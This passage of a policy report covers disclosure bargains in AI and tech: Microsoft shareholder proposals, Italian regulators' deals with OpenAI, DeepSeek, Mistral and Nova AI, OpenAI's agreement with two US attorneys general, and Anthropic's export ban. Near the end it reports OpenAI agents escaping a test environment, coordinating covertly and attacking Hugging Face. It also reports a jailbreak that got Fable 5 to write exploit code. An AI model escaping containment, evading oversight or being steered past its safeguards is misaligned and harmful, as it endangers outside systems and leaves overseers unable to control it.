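The filers held about $80 million of stock, or roughly 0.002% of the company, yet the proposal won 26.34% of the vote in December, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. GeekWire reports that the proxy adviser ISS supported it, which is rare for a first-time proposal, while Glass Lewis opposed it.

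ADL (2025), which campaigns against antisemitism, and its investment affiliate JLens welcomed the defeat and described the proposal as part of the movement to boycott Israel. The proposal's supporting statement concentrated on Gaza but also covered police surveillance in China, and the request did not mention any country. A separate proposal at the same meeting, about data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, won slightly more support, with more than 27% of the vote. That suggests human rights proposals in general could win around a quarter of the votes at Microsoft, whatever some supporters thought about Israel.

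The congregation filed again for 2026, this time with 55 other shareholders who together hold more than $300 million of stock. According to the text published by IPJC, a faith-based justice centre, Microsoft confirmed the Guardian's claims in June 2026, and this led it to end a contract with an Israeli unit.

The proposal gets the date wrong. Microsoft announced both the supporting evidence and the cut-off on 25 September 2025, in a post that the proposal's own footnote cites. In June 2026 the company reported only that the findings "remain the same". "Confirmed" is also too strong, because Microsoft said it had found evidence for elements of the reporting and never examined the stored recordings. The wrong date makes Microsoft look as though it took ten months to act instead of seven weeks, which gives the board an easy reply to the proposal.

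Shareholders will vote on the proposal on 8 December 2026. If it gets about as much support as last year, the congregation will be able to file it again.

### The contracts that the deal was about

The deal was about US police and immigration agencies, so Microsoft's dealings with those customers are a better test of it than Gaza, which has dominated the argument since 2025. But there is little public information about those dealings.

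Microsoft had paused sales of facial recognition to police departments before the deal, so the deal did not cause the pause. Foley Hoag advised Microsoft to mention human rights in its contracts with government agencies and to offer them training. Nothing public shows how many of these contracts Microsoft changed, or whether any agency took the training.

Meanwhile, ICE appears to have become a bigger Microsoft customer. Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites reports that the agency's reliance on Microsoft's cloud tripled in the second half of 2025, during a crackdown on immigration. Microsoft says it does not believe ICE is using the cloud for mass surveillance, although employees have raised that concern in internal ethics reports. The company gave a similar assurance about Israel in May 2025.

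Growth in sales doesn't by itself breach the deal, which required an assessment and left Microsoft free to keep selling. It also doesn't show that ICE is misusing the products. But the investors wanted to know whether particular contracts were harming people, and they are still asking five years later. The deal hasn't passed the conduct check on its original subject.

The assessment did give the congregation material it could use. Ekō and its partners based part of their 2025 case on Foley Hoag's findings about weak procedures and its unfulfilled suggestion of a military review. The assessment helped investors write a more specific demand, though it had little visible effect on Microsoft's sales.

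### The 2022 deal on lobbying

Microsoft made its 2022 deal on lobbying while Foley Hoag was still working on the human rights assessment. The lobbying proposal had won 38% of the vote a year earlier, and the Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace then filed it again.

The sisters had wanted a public report, with a plan to deal with any conflict between the company's lobbying and its principles. According to Open MIC, Microsoft instead promised to disclose more clearly its lobbying and how that lobbying fits company policy, and to give a board committee the opportunity to review the subject each year. The settlement announcement mentions neither a separate report nor a plan for resolving conflicts.

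The promise is hard to test. Open MIC's announcement gives no deadline and no list of what Microsoft would publish, and even a brief committee discussion would count as an "opportunity" to review lobbying. A reader could compare Microsoft's lobbying disclosures before and after November 2022, but the committee's discussions are private. Whether Microsoft kept either promise is unconfirmed, and there is no public evidence that it lobbied differently as a result.

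Sister Susan Francois, a leader of the congregation, said in 2022 that Microsoft's "dedication to transparency" encouraged her. Her congregation is one of the shareholders behind the 2026 due diligence proposal.

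## When a regulator lifts a ban or closes a case in return for disclosure

A regulator can stop a company from offering its product, which is a stronger threat than an awkward investor vote. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that barred OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT became unavailable there. Within about four weeks, OpenAI had published new notices, added new controls and returned to the Italian market.

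Two years later, another Italian regulator, the competition authority AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, took a gentler approach. It investigated the companies behind three chatbots, DeepSeek, Mistral's Le Chat and Nova AI, and closed each case when the company offered binding commitments, which are promises the regulator can enforce once it accepts them.

### Nine conditions for ChatGPT's return

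The ChatGPT case began on 20 March 2023, when a software fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some paying customers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The fault affected up to 440 people in Italy, according to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the authority later fined OpenAI. Once the Garante looked into the service, it objected that OpenAI had not properly told people that it trained its models on their data, had no clear legal basis for doing so and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.

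On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the halt if OpenAI met nine conditions. By then OpenAI had supplied information and offered to cooperate, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later heard its appeal. The Garante wrote the conditions itself, so OpenAI had less say in the terms than UnitedHealth had with SHARE. In both cases, though, the company would publish certain things in return for an end to the pressure.

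In its press release *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet most of its conditions, until 15 May for an information campaign, until 31 May for a plan to verify ages, and until 30 September to have a working age verification system. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven conditions due that month, and ChatGPT became available again.

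The table combines two of the nine conditions, which both concerned the privacy notice.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Explain training to users and non-users, and show the notice before people register | Published a privacy policy and help pages that covered training, with links on the home, login and sign-up pages | Notice |
| Stop relying on a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | Chose "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent but lets people object | Legal position |
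| Let people in Italy, including non-users, object to training on their data | Added a web form | Control |
| Let people correct false information about themselves, or delete their data if correction is impossible | Took requests by form or email and said it was still researching correction | Partial control |
| Let users keep their own conversations out of training | Offered an opt-out form | Control |
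| Ask users their age and turn away minors | Blocked people who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed | Control that relies on honesty |
| Verify ages | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company | Control |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with contents agreed in advance | Gave a newspaper interview, bought newspaper space, added a web page and proposed a video | Notice, which the Garante rejected |

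### What people could do with the changes

The objection form was probably the most valuable result for people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had collected text about them from the internet, but its old privacy policy covered only its users. The new notice told them about the training, and the form let them object to it.

OpenAI's users gained less, because they could already keep their conversations out of training. The company told the Garante that users could opt out through its support service from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and through an online form from February 2023. The condition made the form easier to find, which only narrowly passes the novelty check.

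The right to correct false information was the weakest of the controls. In November 2023 OpenAI said that it corrected errors where it could, for instance by training the model further, and otherwise kept the person's information out of the answers. If ChatGPT wrongly described someone as a criminal, OpenAI might therefore withhold the information instead of correcting it. That still helps the person, but the Garante had asked for correction first.

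OpenAI's age checks also fell short of what the Garante had ordered. In April the Garante required the company to exclude everyone who declared an age under 18. OpenAI instead let teenagers in if they ticked a box about their parents, and a ten-year-old could get past both checks by entering a false date of birth. Even so, the Garante later counted this age gate in the company's favour.

The verification system that followed was a stronger check because users could no longer pass by lying about their date of birth. OpenAI first sent the Garante a list of options, including Italy's public digital identity system, and the Garante replied that the company had to choose. In September 2023 OpenAI chose Yoti, and after a short trial it settled on three methods: a selfie that software uses to estimate the user's age, a scan of an identity document, or a small temporary charge to a credit card. Yoti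 tells OpenAI only the result. The selfie estimates were off by an average of 1.79 years, so some 12-year-olds would pass as 13.

There is also unusually good evidence of why OpenAI introduced this system. It did so only for users in Italy, while running the same product elsewhere without it, so the Garante's condition is by far the most likely explanation. OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, required age verification, and that it had complied voluntarily. If OpenAI was right about the law, the Garante got something it could not have legally required.

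It is less clear that the Garante deserves credit for the new notices. On 11 January 2023, OpenAI and its outside lawyers had begun to document a legal basis for training, and they had a draft by 24 February. OpenAI had also updated its privacy policy two weeks before the halt. Some of the April text might have appeared by the summer without any order. But the old policy was only in English and omitted non-users, and there is no sign that OpenAI was about to change either of those things.

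OpenAI argued that the information was already public. It pointed to more than 170 posts, papers and other documents since 2016, some of which described how it trained language models on text from the internet. The Garante answered that ordinary people had no reason to look for research papers, and even less reason to expect that a company they had never dealt with was using their data. The effect of putting mine safety records into financial reports supports the Garante's argument.

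It is unconfirmed how many people used the new controls and whether OpenAI then kept their data out of later models. So ChatGPT passes the conduct check for age verification and for having the forms, but not yet for how OpenAI handled the data.

OpenAI gave some of the most specific information in answer to the Garante's questions, not to meet its conditions. The company said that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and that it could not exclude personal information from training in advance. The public learned this because the Garante included the answers in its 2024 decision. Similarly, the patients' lawsuit against UnitedHealth produced facts that were not in the company's report.

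### The information campaign

Two conditions were still open when the halt ended, and one of them went wrong.

The Garante wanted a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell people that OpenAI had probably collected their data and that they could have it deleted. OpenAI was supposed to agree the contents with the Garante first. Instead, on the day of the deadline, it reported a campaign it had already begun. The newspaper *La Repubblica* had printed an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, in its business supplement, and OpenAI had bought space in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. OpenAI also suggested that the Garante help it with a video.

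Three days later, the Garante objected that it had not agreed to any of this. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national radio and television. In June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended audience. It also refused to let OpenAI use the Garante's logo.

OpenAI blamed the short time it had, its small staff and its lack of experience with such campaigns, and said that at worst it had misread the order. This defence has some merit, because a month is not long to plan a national campaign in a foreign country, and the order set no minimum number of broadcasts or people reached. But the requirement to agree the contents beforehand was clear, and OpenAI could have met it by sending a letter.

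The halt had ended by then. The Garante had kept the right to act again if OpenAI did too little, but it would have struggled to justify shutting down a service with 1.8 million monthly users in Italy over an advertising campaign. It didn't reimpose the halt, and it opened formal proceedings only in January 2024.

### What the €15 million fine punished

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Much of the fine had nothing to do with the 2023 conditions:

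| Reason for the fine | Amount | When OpenAI did it |
|---|---|---|
| No documented legal basis for training, inadequate notices and no age checks | €9,000,000 | Before the halt |
| Failure to report the March 2023 fault to the Garante | €320,000 | Before the halt |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 | After ChatGPT's return |

About 38% of the fine was therefore for breaking a condition, only one of the nine, and the other 62% was for what OpenAI had done before the halt. The company's concessions in April 2023 had restored its service but had not ended the investigation. The Garante had said the investigation would continue in the press release that announced the conditions.

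The Garante treated the other promises OpenAI had kept, which were the new privacy notices, the age gate and the limits on personal data in training, as mitigating factors, though it did not say how much they reduced the penalty. As part of the penalty, it also ordered a new six-month campaign across the same media to try to get what the earlier agreement had not delivered.

A commentator writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) questioned the size of the fine, which was close to the €20 million that the Garante had imposed on Clearview AI, a company notorious for mass biometric surveillance. But the commentator thought it hard to dispute the underlying findings that ChatGPT had launched in Europe without an adequate legal basis, proper notices or age checks.

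### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. The order to run the campaign was suspended automatically. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it.

Under the GDPR, if a company operates across the EU from an office in one member state, that country's regulator normally leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could act for its own country. The company formed an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. This recognition came 20 days after the Garante opened its formal proceedings and almost nine months before the Garante imposed the fine.

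The court had to decide what happens to a pending case when the lead authority changes. It relied mainly on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. According to the opinion, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first one has made its final decision.

The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing infringements. OpenAI had committed the infringements in the decision before February 2024, and the Garante had already sent Ireland the parts of the file about continuing problems, including the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. The court disagreed. It noted that the opinion described the question as arising "mainly" in continuing cases, which does not limit it to them. It also reasoned that a regulator's power would otherwise depend on how someone classified each infringement, and a court would have to examine the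 merits before it knew whether the regulator could act. Finally, it pointed out that other national authorities had also passed their OpenAI cases to Ireland.

OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal. Because the court accepted the first, it did not rule on the rest, including the company's claim that the Garante had been wrong about the campaign. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress this point. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its conditions.

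The judgment also does not affect the 2023 bargain, because OpenAI had asked the court to annul only the later decision. On the court's reasoning, the Garante could have fined OpenAI for the campaign at any time before 15 February 2024. It had about nine months to do so after the missed deadline, but used them to pursue a broader case. A narrow decision on the campaign in the summer of 2023 would have been safer, although it could still have failed on other grounds.

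The Garante has temporarily removed the text of the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* from its website, where a notice cites the judgment as the reason. The document contains the fullest account of what OpenAI did to meet the regulator's conditions, and copies survive elsewhere.

### How three chatbot companies settled with AGCM

Between April and June 2025, AGCM opened cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and Scaleup, the Turkish company behind Nova AI. It suspected that they had not warned Italian consumers clearly enough about hallucination, in which a chatbot presents wrong or invented information as fact. DeepSeek and Mistral develop their own models, while Nova AI mainly gives its customers access to models from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

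Italian consumer law lets a company under investigation propose commitments. If AGCM accepts that they would remove the possible unfairness, they become compulsory, and AGCM closes the case without finding that the company broke the law. The company avoids a fine, and AGCM gets a change in the product without having to prove its case.

| Company | Warnings and documents | Other commitments | Time allowed |
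|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A permanent Italian warning below the chat box and another on the sign-up page; an extra warning on medical, legal and financial answers; terms of use in Italian | Work to reduce false output; staff training in Italian consumer law | 90 days |
| Mistral | A permanent Italian warning on the website and in the app; a fuller explanation of errors in the terms; more links to those terms; the whole website in Italian | None | Four months for the website; the rest was already in place |
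| Nova AI | An Italian warning in the chat and on the sign-up page, with a link to Italian terms | A clearer description of the service as a single interface to other companies' models; price screens that show what each plan includes | 60 days |

The AGCM accepted DeepSeek's commitments on 16 December 2025 (AGCM, 2025) and Mistral's on 17 February 2026 (AGCM, 2026). It accepted Nova AI's on 21 April, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that describes all three sets.

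A company that breaks its commitments faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million. If it does so repeatedly, AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days. AGCM can also reopen the investigation if the company breaks its commitments, the facts change, or the company gave it incomplete or misleading information. The last ground is valuable because it lets AGCM return to a case it closed on misleading information, whereas an investor who withdraws a proposal because of a misleading promise can't revive that year's vote.

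DeepSeek's old warnings were in English even when the user wrote in Italian, and said only that the text was AI-generated and "for reference only". The new warning, in Italian, tells users to check every answer because it may contain inaccuracies. AGCM believed the Italian terms would be the site's first country-specific version, so DeepSeek probably would not have produced them without the case.

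Mistral had less to change. It told AGCM that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, and that its help centre already had a page on the subject. It had also begun promoting Le Chat in Italy through a partnership with the telecoms company Iliad on 29 May 2025, five days before the investigation opened. That launch gave Mistral its own reason to translate its terms, and its commitments linked the Italian version to the launch. Mistral also said in the commitments that it had already added warnings. The investigation probably made the warnings more prominent, but Mistral's case is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's that the investigation caused the changes.

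By the time AGCM accepted the deal, Mistral had done everything it had promised except translate its website. Unlike SHARE, AGCM could therefore look at most of the changes before it gave anything up.

### DeepSeek's promise to reduce false output

DeepSeek was the only one of the three to promise a better model as well as better warnings. AGCM said the warnings alone would have been enough, but it welcomed the extra commitment as an experiment in how AI models correct themselves.

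In its commitments, DeepSeek (2025) describes work at three stages. It will filter unreliable material out of the data before training. It will then refine the model with specially written questions and answers, and with a system that penalises false output. When people use the chatbot, it can search the internet and prioritise authoritative sources.

These methods are all sensible, but the document gives no starting error rate, no target and no test for measuring progress, so a breach would be very hard to prove. If DeepSeek's next model invented as many court cases as the last one, the company could still show that it had filtered its data and written its questions. PPC Land also notes that DeepSeek has to report that it has taken the measures, but not that errors have fallen.

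Several of the measures were also already in place. DeepSeek writes that it "has built" the questions and answers, "has optimised" the system of penalties and has given the model access to internet search. Earlier in the case, it had cited its use of outside sources as evidence that it was already doing enough. AGCM's decision describes much the same work as something DeepSeek would do in the future. The staff training and some further questions and answers appear to be new, but most of the plan is what a competitive developer does anyway.

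Every large developer is trying to reduce errors, so DeepSeek's models may well make fewer mistakes in 2027 than in 2025. That improvement would be evidence that the deal had an effect only if it were larger than the improvement at developers that made no such promise.

### Does a permanent warning change what people do?

The warnings should be judged by whether they change users' behavior, because a banner achieves nothing if people read it once and go on trusting the answers.

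AGCM considered the banners effective because of their wording, language, colour and type size, and because they link to the terms of use. It concluded that consumers would be able to make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the chatbots. It cited no experiment to support this, and none of the three companies had to measure whether people checked more answers after the banner appeared.

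Warning ChatGPT users about inaccurate answers may not have stopped them from trusting those answers. OpenAI told the Garante that it had given such warnings since the launch in November 2022, including in a pop-up window. But in May 2024 a task force of European data protection regulators thought people were still likely to take ChatGPT's output as accurate, whether or not it was. The task force still wanted clear warnings, but said they did not excuse OpenAI from working on accuracy. The regulators were judging how users would treat the output, not measuring it, and may have underestimated them.

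A permanent banner will probably achieve little, because it is the same under correct and invented answers and so can't help anyone decide which ones to check. Someone who took it literally would check every answer, and would then have little use for the chatbot. Most people will presumably keep using it as they did before.

DeepSeek's extra warning on medical, legal and financial answers is more promising because it appears where a mistake could do the most harm. Still, the same warning appears on right and wrong answers about a drug dose. A warning that appeared only when the model's confidence was low would be more informative, but none of the three companies promised that.

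DeepSeek could test the effect of its Italian banner without much difficulty. It shows the banner to people who write in Italian, so it could compare how often they ask for sources or open the linked terms before and after the change, using people who write in other languages as a comparison group. A better test would show the banner to a random half of users and compare how often each half notices planted errors. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that DeepSeek delivered the warnings will be stronger than the evidence that they changed anyone's conduct.

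A clear warning in the user's own language costs little to provide, and some people may learn from it, especially those new to chatbots. It also stops a company from hiding the problem in English terms of use. These benefits matter for consumer law, even if users mistakenly trust the chatbot almost as often as before.

### Who checks that the companies complied

DeepSeek and Mistral had 120 days from receiving AGCM's decision to tell it that they had carried out their commitments, and Nova AI had 90 days. All three deadlines have now passed. If AGCM notified the companies promptly, they fell in mid-April for DeepSeek, mid-June for Mistral and late July for Nova AI.

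The reports go to AGCM, and the decisions for DeepSeek and Mistral do not require anyone to publish them. Whether the companies filed them on time, and what they contain, is unconfirmed. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), the press release of 30 April, gives some evidence that the companies did what they had agreed to do. It says that permanent warnings "have therefore been added below the chat windows". But Nova AI still had most of its 60 days left then, so the sentence may describe what the companies had agreed to do rather than what an inspection found.

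Outsiders can check most of this. Anyone can open DeepSeek, type a question in Italian and see whether the banner appears, so the warnings are easier to verify than almost anything investors obtained from UnitedHealth, Disney or Microsoft. Only the work on false output can't be checked without the private report.

Collecting a fine could be harder, since DeepSeek has no office outside China. AGCM tried to notify it of the investigation on 2 April 2025, got no answer and published the notice in its bulletin in June. DeepSeek asked to see the file in late August and proposed commitments in September. It cooperated after that, and it has reason to continue if it wants Italian customers. But it had already removed its app from Italian app stores in January 2025 and offers its service free, so AGCM has less leverage over it than over a company that earns money in Italy.

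A company that settles with AGCM could still face action from AGCom, the Italian communications regulator. AGCM had to ask AGCom for its opinion in each case. AGCom declined to give one and claimed jurisdiction, arguing that the chatbots work like search engines and fall under the EU's Digital Services Act. AGCM replied that chatbots also write poems and solve equations without searching for anything, and that consumer law applies regardless. AGCom reserved the right to take its own action.

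This poses less of a risk here than the apparently similar flaw that undid the ChatGPT fine. OpenAI challenged its penalty to avoid paying it, but a company that has avoided a penalty by writing its own commitments has little reason to ask a court whether the regulator was entitled to accept them. It might do so later if AGCM fined it for a breach.

The commitments formally bind only the companies that made them. In a lawyers' summary of the DeepSeek decision, GALA says other developers can still learn from the decision what AGCM regards as effective, which is a warning that stays visible during use and is in the user's own language. Competitors can copy such a warning for very little money, so the three cases may have a wider effect than their terms suggest.

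### How the regulators' deals compare with the investors'

| | Investors' deals | Garante and OpenAI | AGCM and the chatbot companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The next quarter at UnitedHealth and late 2022 at Microsoft; none public at Disney or Comcast | A date for every condition, from 30 April to 30 September 2023 | 60 days to four months, then a report to AGCM |
| If the company breaks its promise | The investor can file another proposal | A new halt or a fine | A reopened case, a fine of up to €10 million or a suspension |
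| Content | Reports about policies, governance and risks | Notices, ways to object and age checks | Warnings and translations, plus DeepSeek's work on its models |

The regulators did better on deadlines. Every condition and commitment had one, and the companies seem to have met most of the deadlines that outsiders can check. Microsoft's human rights assessment came about six months late without any penalty.

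The threat of a halt also worked much faster than the threat of a vote. OpenAI rewrote its notices and built new forms within a month, while a shareholder proposal can take most of a year to reach a meeting. This is partly because OpenAI had no access to a whole country during the halt, while UnitedHealth risked only a non-binding vote. Few regulators can or should use such a strong threat often, and the halt left Italian users without a service they liked for a month.

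Regulators have less of an advantage over investors in enforcing promises than it seems. Of the two authorities, only the Garante is known to have punished a broken promise, and a court annulled the penalty 16 months later. The law clearly allows AGCM to fine the three companies, but this power remains untested. An investor's threat to file again is much weaker, but no court has to approve it.

The disclosures that regulators and investors obtained differ most in content. The Garante and AGCM obtained changes that people can see or use, such as a form, an age check or a warning in Italian. After three investigations, Italian users have been warned that a chatbot may be wrong, but they have not been told how often. The investors asked how companies govern AI and whom it might harm. Foley Hoag's assessment revealed more to the public about how Microsoft works internally than AGCM's commitments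 did about DeepSeek or Mistral.

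## When the information goes to officials and not to the public

Anyone can check whether DeepSeek shows the warning it promised AGCM, but two American bargains with AI developers are harder to check. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure in return for promises that included notifying them and meeting with them. In June 2026 the US government let Anthropic bring back two models after the company agreed to report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models.

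### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. The state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, in this case "all of humanity". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California intervened, OpenAI proposed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

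Bonta was prepared to sue, according to a report relayed by Asianet Newsable, but decided not to after OpenAI agreed to several terms. His office and OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object either.

The memorandum is public, so outsiders know what OpenAI promised even where only officials see the result. Two groups critical of the restructuring have compared those promises with what OpenAI did. Not For Private Gain (2026) published its review in September, and the *OpenAI Report Card* came out a year after the deal. The table lists the main duties on notice, access and safety.

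| What OpenAI promised | Who sees it | What is known since |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its own shares or a move out of California | California's attorney general | Unconfirmed whether OpenAI has had to give notice |
| Senior managers available to meet every quarter and nonprofit directors twice a year, with timely information beforehand | California's attorney general | Unconfirmed whether they met |
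| Advance notice of significant changes in governance | Delaware's attorney general | Unconfirmed |
| A contract that gives the nonprofit's safety committee an effective right of approval over safety decisions | California's attorney general receives a copy | Critics were still asking for the wording in September 2026 |
| A safety committee that can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it | OpenAI | The committee formally asked for two delays, on unknown dates |
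| A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, within a year | The public | Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined on 9 September 2026 |
| A report on progress towards the mission, at least once a year | The public | First one due around late October 2026; publication unconfirmed |

The 21-day notice gives California time to act but no veto. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, and the attorney general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense. But all four triggers for the notice are corporate events, and the memorandum doesn't specifically require OpenAI to tell the attorney general when a model escapes from a test or breaks into another company's computers. Its closest requirement is a general one to provide "timely information about its operations" around the regular meetings.

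Critics disagreed about how much the deal achieved. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

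The two delays are some evidence against Weissman's view. The public learned about them only through the *Musk v. Altman* trial, where Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified about them and said nobody had pushed back. The delays are weaker evidence that the deal changed OpenAI's conduct. The committee got its authority from a board decision in September 2024, and the memorandum says the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release. Without dates for the delays, an outsider can't tell whether they came before or after the deal.

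Christiano's appointment is easier to judge. It came about six weeks before the deadline, so it passes the delivery check. The deadline is a good explanation for why OpenAI added a director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and a safety scandal that summer may explain why it chose someone with his background.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Not For Private Gain's review describes several missed warnings. AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages since May. In late June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and restarted the tests three days later. After the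 attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI says the safety committee is overseeing its investigation. It is not publicly known whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings or whether OpenAI mentioned them to either attorney general.

Both attorneys general later took stronger steps than a meeting. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In early November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had served its own subpoena. Two weeks later, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

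The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had recently told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all these incidents. In the state's account, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The court has not yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

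If the allegations are right, the promised meetings and "timely information" did not give California what it wanted to know about the most serious safety failure since the deal. A subpoena alone wouldn't prove that, since investigators often subpoena cooperative companies too.

Bonta could sue because he had given up very little. He had agreed not to object to the restructuring, but only if OpenAI had left out no material facts, and the memorandum preserves both sides' rights in any other litigation. The complaint relies on state law about unfair competition and public nuisance, which applied to OpenAI before the deal. But he lost the chance to stop the restructuring before it happened, and a court would find it much harder to undo now.

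### How Anthropic lost two models and got them back

The federal government's bargain with Anthropic took 18 days. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few cyber-defence partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

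Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive personally called the Treasury Secretary about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the broader reason that military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia might get hold of the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

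The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security explains that export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence.

On 26 June officials let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Anthropic gave in return

The outline of what Anthropic gave is public, but most of the detail isn't. Reuters saw Lutnick's letter lifting the restrictions. DW reports that, according to the letter, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

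Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often.

The classifier is a change in conduct, and there is good evidence that the government's pressure caused it. Anthropic built it during the ban to stop the technique that had alarmed officials. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that before the order the White House had asked Anthropic to patch or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company's chief executive had refused.

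It is doubtful that the change made anyone much safer. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

The promises about information are harder to assess. Anthropic listed four commitments:

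- early government access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, and about patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a shared voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic said that the list combined existing work with new proposals, and it had been letting government partners test models before release for nearly two years. An outsider therefore can't separate what it conceded in June from what it was already doing. The company also doesn't give the amount of computing power or the number of days of access. It doesn't say whether Lutnick required all four commitments or Anthropic volunteered some of them.

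These promises have a much stronger threat behind them than the ones AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The law firm Spencer Fane quotes the letter's final paragraph, which lets the department bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Because of the first condition, the department could bring the requirement back even if Anthropic kept every promise.

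The public has little evidence besides Lutnick's word of whether the company has kept its promises. In September he told Axios that it had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

### The framework that outsiders can't read

Ten days before the ban on Anthropic's models, the president signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

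Under the order, access lasts up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public launch may come after that. The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

OpenAI seemed to need permission for its next release. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limit, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No public document lists what OpenAI had to show officials to get that approval.

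The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes the administration on much else, but the sequence of events supports its point about pressure. The events are weaker evidence about the framework itself, because officials had not finished it when they restricted either company.

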